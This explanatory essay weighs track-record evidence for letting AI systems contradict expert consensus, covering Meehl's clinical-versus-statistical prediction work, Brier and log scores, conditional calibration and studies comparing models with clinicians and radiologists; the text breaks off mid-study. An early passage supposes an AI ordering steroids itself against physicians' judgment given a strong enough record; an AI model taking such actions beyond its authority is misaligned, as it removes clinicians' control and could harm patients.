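# Track-record evidence for letting AI systems depart from expert consensus

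## What does it mean to let an AI system contradict experts on the strength of its record?

AI systems now answer many questions that people once took only to professionals, such as what disease a patient has or where a hurricane will come ashore. The AI and the professionals often agree. When they differ, somebody has to decide which answer to use, and one way is to compare how each has done on similar questions. Researchers have been making that kind of comparison since at least 1928, when the alternative to professional judgment was a tally of facts about prisoners applying for parole.

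Suppose a 68-year-old woman comes to a hospital after three weeks of fever, weight loss and headache. Her physicians suspect an infection and start antibiotics. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, reads the same chart and diagnoses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause sudden and permanent blindness. The physicians consider this diagnosis and reject it. The usual treatment is a high dose of steroids, which weaken the immune system and could do serious harm if the physicians are right about the infection. Should the model maintain its diagnosis?

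The model and the physicians can both give reasons, but a record of past cases would help more. Suppose the hospital had kept both sides' answers for 400 earlier patients with unexplained fever, and biopsies or the later course of the illness had settled who was right. If the model had been right in seven of every ten cases where the two sides disagreed, the physicians' rejection would be a weak reason for it to back down. If it had been right in two of ten, it should probably back down at once, however good its explanation sounds.

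"Expert consensus" here means the answer that most qualified people in a field give, or an aggregate that stands for it, such as a clinical guideline, a panel's verdict or a market price. If the guideline recommends testing this patient for arteritis, the model's answer differs from that of her three doctors on the ward but matches the consensus. A "departure" occurs when an AI system gives or acts on an answer that differs from expert consensus. A "track record" is a stated system's past judgments on a stated kind of question, scored against known outcomes.

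An AI system can depart from expert consensus to different degrees. In the mildest case, it mentions the dissenting view, for example by reporting infection as the most likely diagnosis and adding that arteritis would also fit. A bolder system gives arteritis as its answer but leaves the decision to the physicians. In the most extreme case, the system acts on its own view, for instance by ordering steroids itself. The system needs a stronger track record as it moves from mentioning to acting, because a mention can take as little as a minute of a doctor's attention, while a wrong order can kill the patient.

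The companies that build such models publish policies on how the models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final authority on its vision for its Claude models. OpenAI asks its models to default to objectivity and, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, to follow a chain of command instead of pursuing humanity's benefit on their own initiative. These policies describe what the developer intends, but whether this model should be believed about this kind of patient depends on its past answers.

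Without such answers, deference is the sensible default. A consensus draws on more cases than any one observer has seen, and colleagues have had time to find some of its mistakes. Someone who contradicts it alone has usually missed something. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) puts rough numbers on a similar claim, a clinician's claim to predict better than a proven formula. In its hypothetical example, 20 studies test five clinicians each, and one or two of the hundred beat the formula. Any clinician who claims to be in that top 1% therefore starts from a low prior probability and needs data to support the claim. A model that contradicts a profession's consensus needs such data too.

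Deference can still fail, because pooling opinions removes only the errors that people make independently. Physicians who learned from the same textbooks can all overlook the same disease, and asking twelve of them is then not much better than asking one. Grove and Meehl mention Alfred Wegener, whose hypothesis of continental drift geologists long ridiculed and now accept in the form of plate tectonics. His case is a poor guide to policy, because people remember him for being right and don't keep track of the ridiculed who were wrong. A track record also couldn't have helped him much, since he was making one large claim, not a series of similar ones. Track records are better suited to questions that recur and whose answers eventually become known.

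### Formulas against clinicians

Parole is one such question. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois offenders. He took 21 facts about each one, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the offenders. According to Grove and Meehl, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left a sizable share of the cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every offender.

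In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors' predictions of freshman grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and a high school grade record. The counselors had both numbers, plus other test scores, an eight-page form the student had filled out, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 of these comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished the kind of information someone has from the way they combine it, two things people tend to confuse. In the clinical method, people combine the information in their heads, sometimes after discussion with colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, they combine it by a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a table. The procedure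 can use subjective impressions. For example, a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock included psychiatrists' impressions of their patients' character. The scale correctly classified 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff.

In all of Meehl's studies, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. He had scored one study for the clinicians, but a later critic showed that its statistics were inflated and the result was a tie. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on his work, also credits him with convincing psychologists that the two methods were in real competition.

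The largest test of his conclusion was *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), in which Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior. The studies included 617 comparisons, covering predictions from medical diagnosis to parole violation and success in job training. The clinicians ranged from people with no experience to medical subspecialists, and the mechanical methods ranged from a cutoff on one variable to early artificial intelligence programs. Both sides had to predict for the same people, so the team excluded studies that let clinicians skip hard cases the formula had to answer. Clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and less in none.

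For each study the team took the median difference between the two methods, and counted it as substantial if it was about the size of the gap between 50% and 60% correct. On average the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. By Grove and Meehl's count, clinicians did better in eight of the 136. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some area where clinicians excel, but the eight studies had nothing obvious in common, and they attributed the results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. Experience and years of training made little or no difference to how well clinicians did against the formula.

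About half of the studies were near-ties, so the numbers are better read as showing that formulas rarely lose than that they usually win. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula because it is generally cheaper. Lower cost is a good reason for a clinic to choose the formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula is right and the clinician wrong about a particular patient. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go much further, arguing that experts should sometimes hand over their caseload to a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old.

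### Objections, and the broken leg

A common reply from clinicians was that nobody needs to choose between statistical prediction and clinical judgment, since a sensible professional uses both. Grove and Meehl answered with the example of a dental school applicant whom the equation expects to do well and the dean's committee expects to do badly. The school still has to either admit or reject him. Doctors likewise have to decide whether to give a patient steroids today, even when the two methods disagree.

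Others doubted that a formula built in one clinic would work in another. Grove and Meehl conceded that it may well lose some accuracy, but a formula that leads by 20% can lose half its lead and still be ahead. A clinic that wants to check can have a trainee count the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred routine cases. Grove and Meehl also pointed out that clinicians take their own habits from one hospital to the next, usually without anybody checking them.

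A deeper objection is that group frequencies don't apply to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport held that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Grove and Meehl replied with a game of Russian roulette. A prisoner who will play only once must choose between a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded and a revolver with one loaded. The odds clearly matter to his choice, even though there is no long run. But Grove and Meehl granted a real difficulty, which is that every person belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency. Ten yes-or-no facts are enough to define 1,024 groups. Narrow groups describe a person better but contain too few people to give a stable frequency, and no rule determines exactly how narrow the group should be.

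The most important objection for AI comes from Meehl himself. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, but he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows this should ignore the equation. Experts often feel that they have a decisive fact like this that the formula lacks, and a physician who rejects a model's diagnosis may feel the same way.

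Grove and Meehl's answer is arithmetic. Where the expert and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their overall accuracy has to come from the cases where they disagree. For a yes-or-no question, let *d* be the share of cases where they disagree and *q* the share of those that the expert gets right. The formula gets the rest right, and the expert's lead in overall accuracy is

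*d* × (2*q* − 1).

This is positive only if *q* is above one half. With 1,000 cases and 200 disagreements, an expert who is right in 90 of the 200 is two percentage points less accurate overall. Experts in the studies were seldom more accurate, so Grove and Meehl concluded that their overrides tend to be wrong. Experts don't notice because they remember the mistakes they caught and forget the ones they introduced.

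Grove and Meehl themselves went on to show that this conclusion is a little hasty. Many disagreements arise because the expert weighs the ordinary facts badly, or differently from one day to the next, rather than because the expert knows a special fact. Suppose that 20 of the 200 disagreements are true broken legs, where the expert does know such a fact, and the expert is right in 18 of them. The other 180 come from inconsistency, and the expert is right in 72. The expert is still right in only 90 cases and still does worse overall, but forbidding overrides in those 20 cases would make the results worse. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They advised allowing overrides but setting a high bar for them.

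The cast meets that standard because anyone can see it and everyone knows how it changes a person's plans for Friday. Few facts about patients are as clear. The woman's physicians would have something close to a broken leg if the laboratory had just phoned to report bacteria in her blood and the result had not yet reached the chart, but not if she merely didn't look to them like someone with arteritis.

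It is uncertain how far all this applies to language models. Grove and his colleagues counted a method as mechanical only if it gave precisely reproducible answers, and consistency was a large part of the formulas' advantage. A language model can answer the same question differently when someone rewords it, or even repeats it exactly. But it can read free text, so it will take a cast into account if someone has recorded it, and it may bring up a rare disease that the physicians have never seen. When they disagree, either the model or the physicians may lack a relevant fact.

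### What a record has to specify

The statement that "AI beats doctors" is too general to settle the case on the ward. The record has to specify the system, including its version and the information it received, because the record of Burgess's tally of 21 facts, for example, is evidence only for that tally. It also has to specify the questions, because success on licensing exams is weak evidence of how well a system can diagnose unexplained fever in a woman of 68. Either side may decline to answer some cases, as the Illinois psychiatrists did, and the record should count those too.

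The value of a track record also depends on which experts the system was compared with. Beating a panel of specialists who had time to think is much better evidence about expert consensus than beating three tired residents. Finally, it depends on what counted as the right answer and who decided it. In the electroshock study, the hospital's own therapy staff judged how well each patient had done, and Grove and Meehl suspected that this made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate than they were. The psychiatrists still lost, so the flaw did not change the result. If they had won, nobody could have known whether they had predicted their patients' recovery or only their colleagues' opinion of it.

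## How should the judgments of models and experts be scored?

The hospital's tally of 400 fever patients counts each diagnosis as right or wrong. That is too crude for doctors, because treatment depends on how likely each disease is, as well as which is most likely. If the 68-year-old woman has a 30% chance of arteritis, infection may still be the best single guess, but her physicians would have good reason to test for arteritis soon because it can blind her. At 1% they might well wait. A model that gives arteritis a 30% chance and one that gives it 1% can both answer infection, and they would then get the same score for her case. A correct diagnosis also counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%.

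Both sides should therefore state probabilities, and the hospital needs a rule for scoring them.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if she doesn't. The penalty for each forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and the Brier score is the average penalty over all cases, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the patient has the disease and 0.81 if she doesn't, while a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 either way. ForecastBench bases its rankings of AI models and people on this score, using questions about future events.

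The rule would be of little use if forecasters could improve their scores by shading their numbers. Suppose a doctor believes the probability is *b* and reports *p*. The penalty she expects is

*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

Her report, *p*, affects only the term (*p* − *b*)², which is zero when *p* equals her actual belief, *b*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The score would lose this property if the penalty were the gap between her report and the outcome, without the square. Her expected penalty would then be *b* + *p*(1 − 2*b*), so a doctor who believed 70% would do best to report 100%.

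The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. As *p* rises, the expected penalty changes at the rate (*p* − *b*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *b* and positive when it is above, so the expected penalty is again lowest at *p* = *b*.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 99.99% chance gets almost the same Brier penalty as one who said 99% (1.00 versus 0.98), but twice the logarithmic penalty (9.2 versus 4.6). A forecaster who said 100% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. That severity makes sense where one overconfident order could kill somebody, but it also means that a single reckless answer can outweigh several hundred good ones.

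### What goes into a Brier score

A Brier score means little without some idea of how hard the questions were. If 1% of patients have a disease, a doctor who says 1% for every one of them scores 0.0099, which looks superb even though she has told nobody anything about any particular patient. In 1973 Allan Murphy split the score into parts that separate skill from difficulty, and according to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) the split is still a usual tool for studying confidence in medicine. Sort the cases into groups by stated probability. Let group *k* contain *n*ₖ of the *N* cases, with stated probability *p*ₖ and observed frequency *o*ₖ, and let *ō* be the frequency over all cases. Then

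Brier score = Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²/*N* − Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)²/*N* + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

The sum with a plus sign measures miscalibration, the gap between what the forecaster said and what happened. The sum with a minus sign measures resolution, which is larger when the forecaster separates high-risk cases from low-risk ones. The remaining term is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions.

In a hypothetical example, three doctors estimate the probability of infection for the same 1,000 patients, 300 of whom are infected. Dr. Adams says 30% for every patient. She is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and her Brier score is 0.21. Dr. Baker says 50% for half of the patients, of whom 250 are infected, and 10% for the other half, of whom 50 are infected. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his resolution of 0.04 improves his score to 0.17. Dr. Cole divides the patients as Baker does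 but says 70% where he says 50%. Her overconfidence adds 0.02, giving her a score of 0.19. Cole is less well calibrated than Adams, but her estimates are more useful for deciding which patients to test first.

Real models show the same trade-off. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on blistering diseases of the mouth. When scored on their confidence in their top diagnosis, the two had nearly equal Brier scores, 0.104 for Claude and 0.109 for Gemini. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 25 percentage points for Claude and 8 for Gemini, so Claude must have done better on the other parts of the score.

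Medical papers often report a different number, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease received a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Halving every probability leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, so *OmniMed-Jev* warns against using the AUC in place of a check on calibration.

### Why good calibration can't justify a departure

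Dr. Adams is an example of one reason. She is perfectly calibrated because she repeats the base rate, the overall frequency of the disease, for every patient, so she has no grounds for contradicting anyone about a particular patient. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) raises the same worry about lending. A bank that assigns every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated over that group, but this harms the members who would reliably repay.

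If the expert consensus is calibrated, a model can be calibrated just by copying it, but its record will then contain no departures from the consensus to evaluate.

A good average score can still mask a model's failures on the questions where it departs from expert consensus. Suppose the experts assign a probability of 70% to each event in a set of questions, the model assigns 90%, and a share *f* of the events happen. The model's Brier score is (0.9 − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*), and the experts' is (0.7 − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The forecast closer to *f* gets the lower, and therefore better, score, so the model beats the experts only if more than 80% of the events happen. At 85% the model scores 0.13 and the experts 0.15. At 72% the model scores 0.234 and the experts 0.202. The logarithmic score sets a slightly higher threshold for the model, about 81.4%, because its 90% is the more confident forecast.

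Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to each of 1,000 events. Experts assign about the same probability to 900 of them, and 828 of those happen. Experts assign 70% to each of the other 100, and 72 of those happen. In total, 900 of the 1,000 events happen, so the model's 90% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the experts are more accurate on the 100 events where they and the model disagree.

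### Calibration given both numbers

To catch this, the hospital has to check calibration separately for each answer the experts might give. Let *p* be the model's probability and *q* the experts' probability for the same case. The strong form of conditional calibration requires that, among the cases where the model says *p* and the experts say *q*, the event happens with frequency *p*, whatever *q* is. When this holds, someone who knows *p* learns nothing more about the outcome from *q*. The experts may still notice a broken leg that the model missed, but if so, it doesn't show up in their probabilities.

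In the example, the condition requires the event to happen in 90 of the 100 disputed questions. If it happens in 85, the model beats the experts but still fails the condition. Suppose a treatment is worth its risks only when the chance of disease is above 87%. The true frequency is 85%, so doctors should withhold the treatment, but they would give it if they relied on the model's 90% rather than the experts' 70%. If the threshold were 75%, doctors should give the treatment, and the model's forecast would lead to the better decision. The Brier score in effect averages over all such thresholds with equal weight, so a model can have the better Brier score and still lead to a worse decision at the threshold a doctor faces.

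Philosophers have worked for decades on a condition closely related to this one, which tells you to adopt an expert's probabilities as your own once you learn them. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls it Reflection and counts a 1988 proposal by Haim Gaifman among its versions. The strong condition extends Reflection to a second opinion, so that you keep the model's *p* even after hearing the experts' *q*.

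Dorst and colleagues think Reflection is too demanding. An expert may be unsure that she is the one who deserves deference. If you learn that she is, you become certain of something she doubts, so you can't adopt all of her opinions. Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring to use that person's probabilities rather than your own for any decision. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate than you on every reasonable measure of accuracy. You can limit this deference to one subject, for example by deferring to a weather forecaster only about tomorrow's rain.

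Someone can pass this test without being perfectly calibrated. The essay *local trust*, on the forum LessWrong, describes Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75%. Whatever the stakes, you would still do at least as well, on average, by letting her choose as by choosing yourself. But the model in the example fails even this easier test at 85%, because anyone facing the 87% threshold would do better using the experts' number.

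Gallow's *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* shows that averaging two forecasts, which would give 80% on the disputed questions, conflicts with trusting either side. Unless you are sure that A and B will never differ, you can't match A's forecast when you know only A's, match B's when you know only B's, and also take a weighted average when they differ. If the average is right, A's forecasts can be calibrated only if B's forecasts average *a* in the cases where A's forecast is *a*, and the reverse must hold for B. The average of A × B then equals both the average of A² and the average of B², so the average of (A − B)² is zero and the two never differ. A hospital that finds both its physicians and its model to be well calibrated therefore can't assume that averaging their forecasts will be calibrated as well.

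Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the result to more ways of combining forecasts. They also notice that under Gallow's conditions, oddly, whether you can trust one expert depends on the features of the other. This dependence seems right when a model departs from expert consensus, since how far to believe the model depends partly on which experts it contradicts.

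Computer scientists began studying conditional calibration out of a concern for fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a predictor multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a small tolerance, inside every group in a specified collection. The collection can include many overlapping groups, as long as each is reasonably large and its members can be identified from the data. To get the strong condition, a hospital would add groups such as "cases in which the experts said 70%." *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) does nearly this. It shows that if an AI's confidence is multicalibrated with respect to a person's confidence in her own predictions, she can act rationally on both and still reach the best decisions.

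A model that fails doesn't have to be discarded, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to adjust any predictor until it is multicalibrated without making it less accurate. The adjustment is hard when there are many possible answers, and *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls full multicalibration practically infeasible for more than a few. A hospital would do better to require multicalibration on the yes-or-no question of whether the woman has arteritis than on a full list of forty diseases.

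### What data would test the condition

A test must record the model's probability, the experts' probability and the outcome for each case. The experts have to commit to their probability before seeing the model's, since otherwise some of the agreement will be imitation. The hospital also has to learn the outcome whether it believed the model or the experts. If doctors biopsy only the patients they themselves suspect of arteritis, the record will lack the patients who matter most here, those whom only the model suspected.

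The harder problem is getting enough data, even for a single pair of probabilities. Suppose experts say 70% and the model says 90% on each of 100 questions, and the event happens in 85 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 77% to 91%. That includes the break-even point of 80%, so nobody could say who is better. With 340 out of 400, the interval runs from about 81% to 88%, which is enough to favor the model and to show that its 90% is too high.

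One way to economize is to pool all the cases and test whether adding the experts' number to the model's improves predictions of the outcome. If it does, the strong condition fails. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a test of this kind and uses it to examine whether emergency physicians' decisions to hospitalize patients draw on information that a common risk score lacks. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) found that although algorithms often beat people on average, human judgment could improve the algorithms' predictions on particular cases, which could be identified in advance. Where that is so, a hospital should let the model depart from the experts only on some kinds of case.

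### Models and clinicians on the same questions

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, a 2021 survey, gave short primary care cases to 553 American practitioners, most of them physicians, and asked how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The practitioners overestimated the probability of disease both before and after testing. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to GPT-4 in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*. As part of a larger study of diagnosis, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) added o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and ran it 100 times on each case.

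The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), lists the median estimates for four of the cases. These are the ones after a positive test result:

| Disease | Reference range | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 50% | 8% | 3% |
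| Cardiac ischemia | 2–11% | 70% | 69% | 11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The practitioners also disagreed widely with one another. For breast cancer, the middle half of their answers ran from 30% to 80%. o1-preview had a smaller average error than the practitioners on 11 of the 12 questions, which included estimates before testing and after negative results. The exception was urinary tract infection after a positive test, where o1-preview was off by an average of 78 points and the practitioners by 62.

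On breast cancer and cardiac ischemia, o1-preview departed from what most practitioners believe and was much closer to the reference. On pneumonia it made the same mistake they did, perhaps because it had learned from text that clinicians wrote. But these numbers are weak evidence about calibration. The reference ranges came from an expert panel that drew on published estimates, so the errors measure distance from the panel's reading of the literature, not from patients' actual outcomes. Four cases are also too few to show how often events given a 90% probability happen, no matter how many people answer them.

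Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, come closer to a proper test. They used the records of 201 patients treated in a Turkish intensive care unit for bleeding from a ruptured artery in the brain. About 30% went on to develop delayed cerebral ischemia, a dangerous complication. GPT-5.5 and two experienced specialists estimated each patient's risk from data up to day 1, day 3 and day 5, without knowing the outcome. The model's Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.189, only about a tenth better than the 0.21 it would have scored by giving every patient a 30% risk. It was decently calibrated, though it tended to overstate the risk slightly by day 5.

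The model ranked patients about as well as the specialists, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75 compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the specialists. However, the model could give any percentage, while the specialists had to choose one of four ranges, and coarse answers produce ties that can lower an AUC. When Ay and colleagues sorted the model's answers into the same four ranges, its AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.72, and on the day 1 data it no longer met their standard for being about as good as either specialist. The four ranges also make conditional calibration harder to test. Even if the model's answers were also sorted into only four groups, the 201 patients would be spread over 16 combinations, with an average of about a dozen in each.

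The model in that study also gave a confidence level for each estimate, but these levels were nearly useless for telling right estimates from wrong ones. They averaged about 74% when the model was right and 73% when it was wrong. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found something similar with photographs of skin conditions. The models were about equally confident whether dermatologists had found a case easy or hard, so sending low-confidence cases to a human would not catch the hard ones. The models were also overconfident, but only in that dermatologists agreed with them less often than their confidence implied. A model that was right when all the dermatologists were wrong would also look overconfident by this measure.

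Calibration errors also cluster in particular kinds of cases. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was usually underconfident, reporting 75% to 85% confidence on questions it nearly always got right. But when moderate signs of Alzheimer-type disease came with conflicting signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, at an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials is a very small sample, but an overall average would hide a gap like this. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested Jev, a model that attaches a probability to each answer. Jev's probabilities matched the observed frequencies well on specialist exam questions but were too high on 52 patient descriptions from the same branch of medicine.

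## How often is the model right when it disagrees with the experts?

Grove and Meehl showed arithmetically that cases on which the model and the physicians agree can't make either more accurate than the other. The useful part of the record is the disagreement set, the cases on which they gave different answers.

To find it, the hospital can sort its cases by who was right. Suppose the 400 fever patients came out like this:

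| | Physicians right | Physicians wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 240 | 56 (*b*) |
| **Model wrong** | 24 (*c*) | 80 |

The model was right about 296 patients (74%) and the physicians about 264 (66%). The 240 patients whom both diagnosed correctly count toward both totals and cancel out. With *n* cases in all, the model's lead in accuracy is

(*b* − *c*)/*n*,

which here is 32/400, or eight percentage points. A model that is more accurate overall must therefore win more disagreements than it loses. Grove and Meehl's formula covered yes-or-no questions, while this one also works when there are forty possible diagnoses.

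With forty possible diagnoses, though, the two sides can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose they gave different wrong answers for 30 of the 80 patients in the last cell. They would then have disagreed about 110 patients, and the model would have been right about 56 of them. That is seven in ten of the disagreements where one side was right, but only about half of all disagreements. A physician deciding whether to give steroids should care about the lower figure, since it allows for the chance that the patient has something neither side thought of.

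The two accuracy figures are not enough to work out how many disagreements the model won and lost. The scores would also be 74% and 66% if the model had won 32 disagreements and lost none, or if it had won 136 and lost 104, a win rate of only 57%.

### Telling a lead from luck

The standard way to check whether such a lead could be luck is McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. If the two sides were equally accurate, each case that only one of them got right would be like the toss of a fair coin. The test gives the probability, *p*, that fair tosses would produce a split at least as lopsided as the real one. Cases that both got right or both got wrong play no part. With small numbers one can count the possible tosses exactly. With larger ones, a good approximation is to calculate

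(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)

and see whether it exceeds 3.84, which happens by luck about 5% of the time. For the hospital it is 32²/80, or 12.8, and *p* is about 0.0003.

In the emergency-room part of the study by Brodeur and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 model named the right diagnosis at triage, or one very close to it, for 67.1% of 76 patients. One of the two physicians it was compared with did so for 55.3%, or about nine fewer patients. The statistical significance of that difference depends on how many patients each diagnosed correctly when the other did not. If o1 alone was right for 12 patients and the physician alone for three, *p* is about 0.035. If the split was 20 to 11, *p* is about 0.15. The percentages fit any split from 9–0 to 34–25, so *p* could be anywhere from 0.004 to about 0.30.

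The main text of the paper doesn't report the split, so the physician could have caught anywhere from zero to 25 diagnoses that o1 missed. It does report significant differences at triage, using a different method (a mixed-effects logistic regression), so the evidence for a real lead doesn't depend on guessing the split. Brodeur and colleagues do give a breakdown for two AI models. On 70 published cases, o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on 17, worse on five and equally well on 48.

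### How many disagreements are enough?

Suppose a model truly wins a share *w* of the disagreements that one side wins. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs about

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*w*(1 − *w*)))² / (*w* − 0.5)²

of them. The total number of cases depends on how often such disagreements come up:

| Model's win rate | Disagreements needed | Cases, if 20% are disagreements | Cases, if 5% are disagreements |
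|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 235 | 940 |
| 60% | 194 | 970 | 3,880 |
| 55% | 783 | 3,915 | 15,660 |

A study of 76 patients is far too small for most of this table. If the two sides disagreed on a fifth of cases, the hospital's 400 patients would be enough to detect a 70% win rate but not a 60% one. These figures are for a single overall win rate. To establish a 60% win rate within a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, a hospital with 5% disagreement would need almost 39,000 cases.

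### When the average misleads

Win rates within groups can be very different from the overall rate. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, counted the disagreements between an AI system and 17 radiologists in Singapore who all read the same 500 mammograms. The AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents, 63% with senior residents and 55% with consultants. But the result against the four consultants combines two opposite ones:

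| | Only the AI right | Only the consultant right |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of women with cancer | 157 | 66 |
| Readings of women without cancer | 17 | 79 |

The AI was better at finding cancer and worse at recognizing healthy women. It was right in 55% of the disagreements because half the women in the study had cancer, a proportion the team chose so that it would need fewer mammograms. In ordinary screening, fewer than 1% of women have cancer. If the same error rates held among 10,000 women of whom 75 had cancer, the AI would be right in about 180 of 970 disagreements, or fewer than one in five. It would be right in more than half only if at least 41% of the women had cancer. A screening program would probably set a higher threshold for the AI to flag a mammogram, which would change these numbers, but the 55% from this sample still doesn't show how often the AI would be right in ordinary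 screening. The 319 disagreements also involved only 145 women, so they provide less evidence than 319 independent cases would.

How often the AI is right can also depend on the type of cancer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women in a German program where two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Biopsies confirmed 115 breast cancers. The AI caught about 23 cancers that the average radiologist missed, but missed eight or nine that the average radiologist caught. For triple-negative cancers, an aggressive kind, the AI caught one that the average radiologist missed, but missed three that the radiologist caught. Four cases are too few to establish that the AI is worse on these tumors, but they show how little we can infer from a good overall result about the cancers a doctor may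 fear most.

Those 115 cancers include none that everyone missed, because a woman had a biopsy only if a radiologist or the AI had flagged her mammogram. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) come closer to counting such cancers in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. They followed patients after 93,326 chest X-rays in England and found that 558 had lung cancer. Both the AI and the radiology report had flagged the X-ray as abnormal in 450 of these cases, only the AI in 53, only the report in 22, and neither in 33. A hospital that reviewed only disagreements would not have reviewed those 33 X-rays. The 33 patients waited a median of 177 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had flagged the X-ray.

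The 53 to 22 split is unlikely to be luck, but there are two reasons to interpret it cautiously. An X-ray counted as abnormal if it showed anything unusual, even something unrelated to the tumor. The people writing the reports could also see the AI's findings, so their reports weren't independent of the AI.

### One expert or many

Beating individual experts is easier than beating their consensus. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and each of five physicians is right on 70%, with everyone making mistakes independently. When the model disagrees with any one physician, it is right 63% of the time. But a majority vote of the five is right on 84% of questions, and when the model disagrees with the majority, it is right only 44% of the time. When all five physicians give the opposite answer, the model is right about one time in 20. Real physicians share many of their mistakes,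 so a real panel would be less reliable than this one. An AI forecaster can likewise beat most traders without being more accurate than the market price.

In the German study, the AI's lead disappeared when Lehnen and colleagues gave the radiologists credit for any cancer that either of the two had flagged. The AI caught 10 cancers that both radiologists had missed, but missed 13 that at least one had caught.

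*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI with seven radiologists who looked for fractures in X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile. Two other consultants, who also had the children's clinical details and earlier X-rays, decided the correct answers. When at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 instances. This is partly because the AI was less accurate than the average radiologist, at 75% per examination compared with 83%. Still, someone using this tool should rarely believe it over five specialists who disagree with it.

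### Studies that judge the disagreements

Often no biopsy can settle a disagreement, so researchers ask other experts who was right. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, did this for 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run by the Cedars-Sinai health system with K Health, the company that built the AI. The AI questioned each patient by chat, read the medical record and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the decisions.

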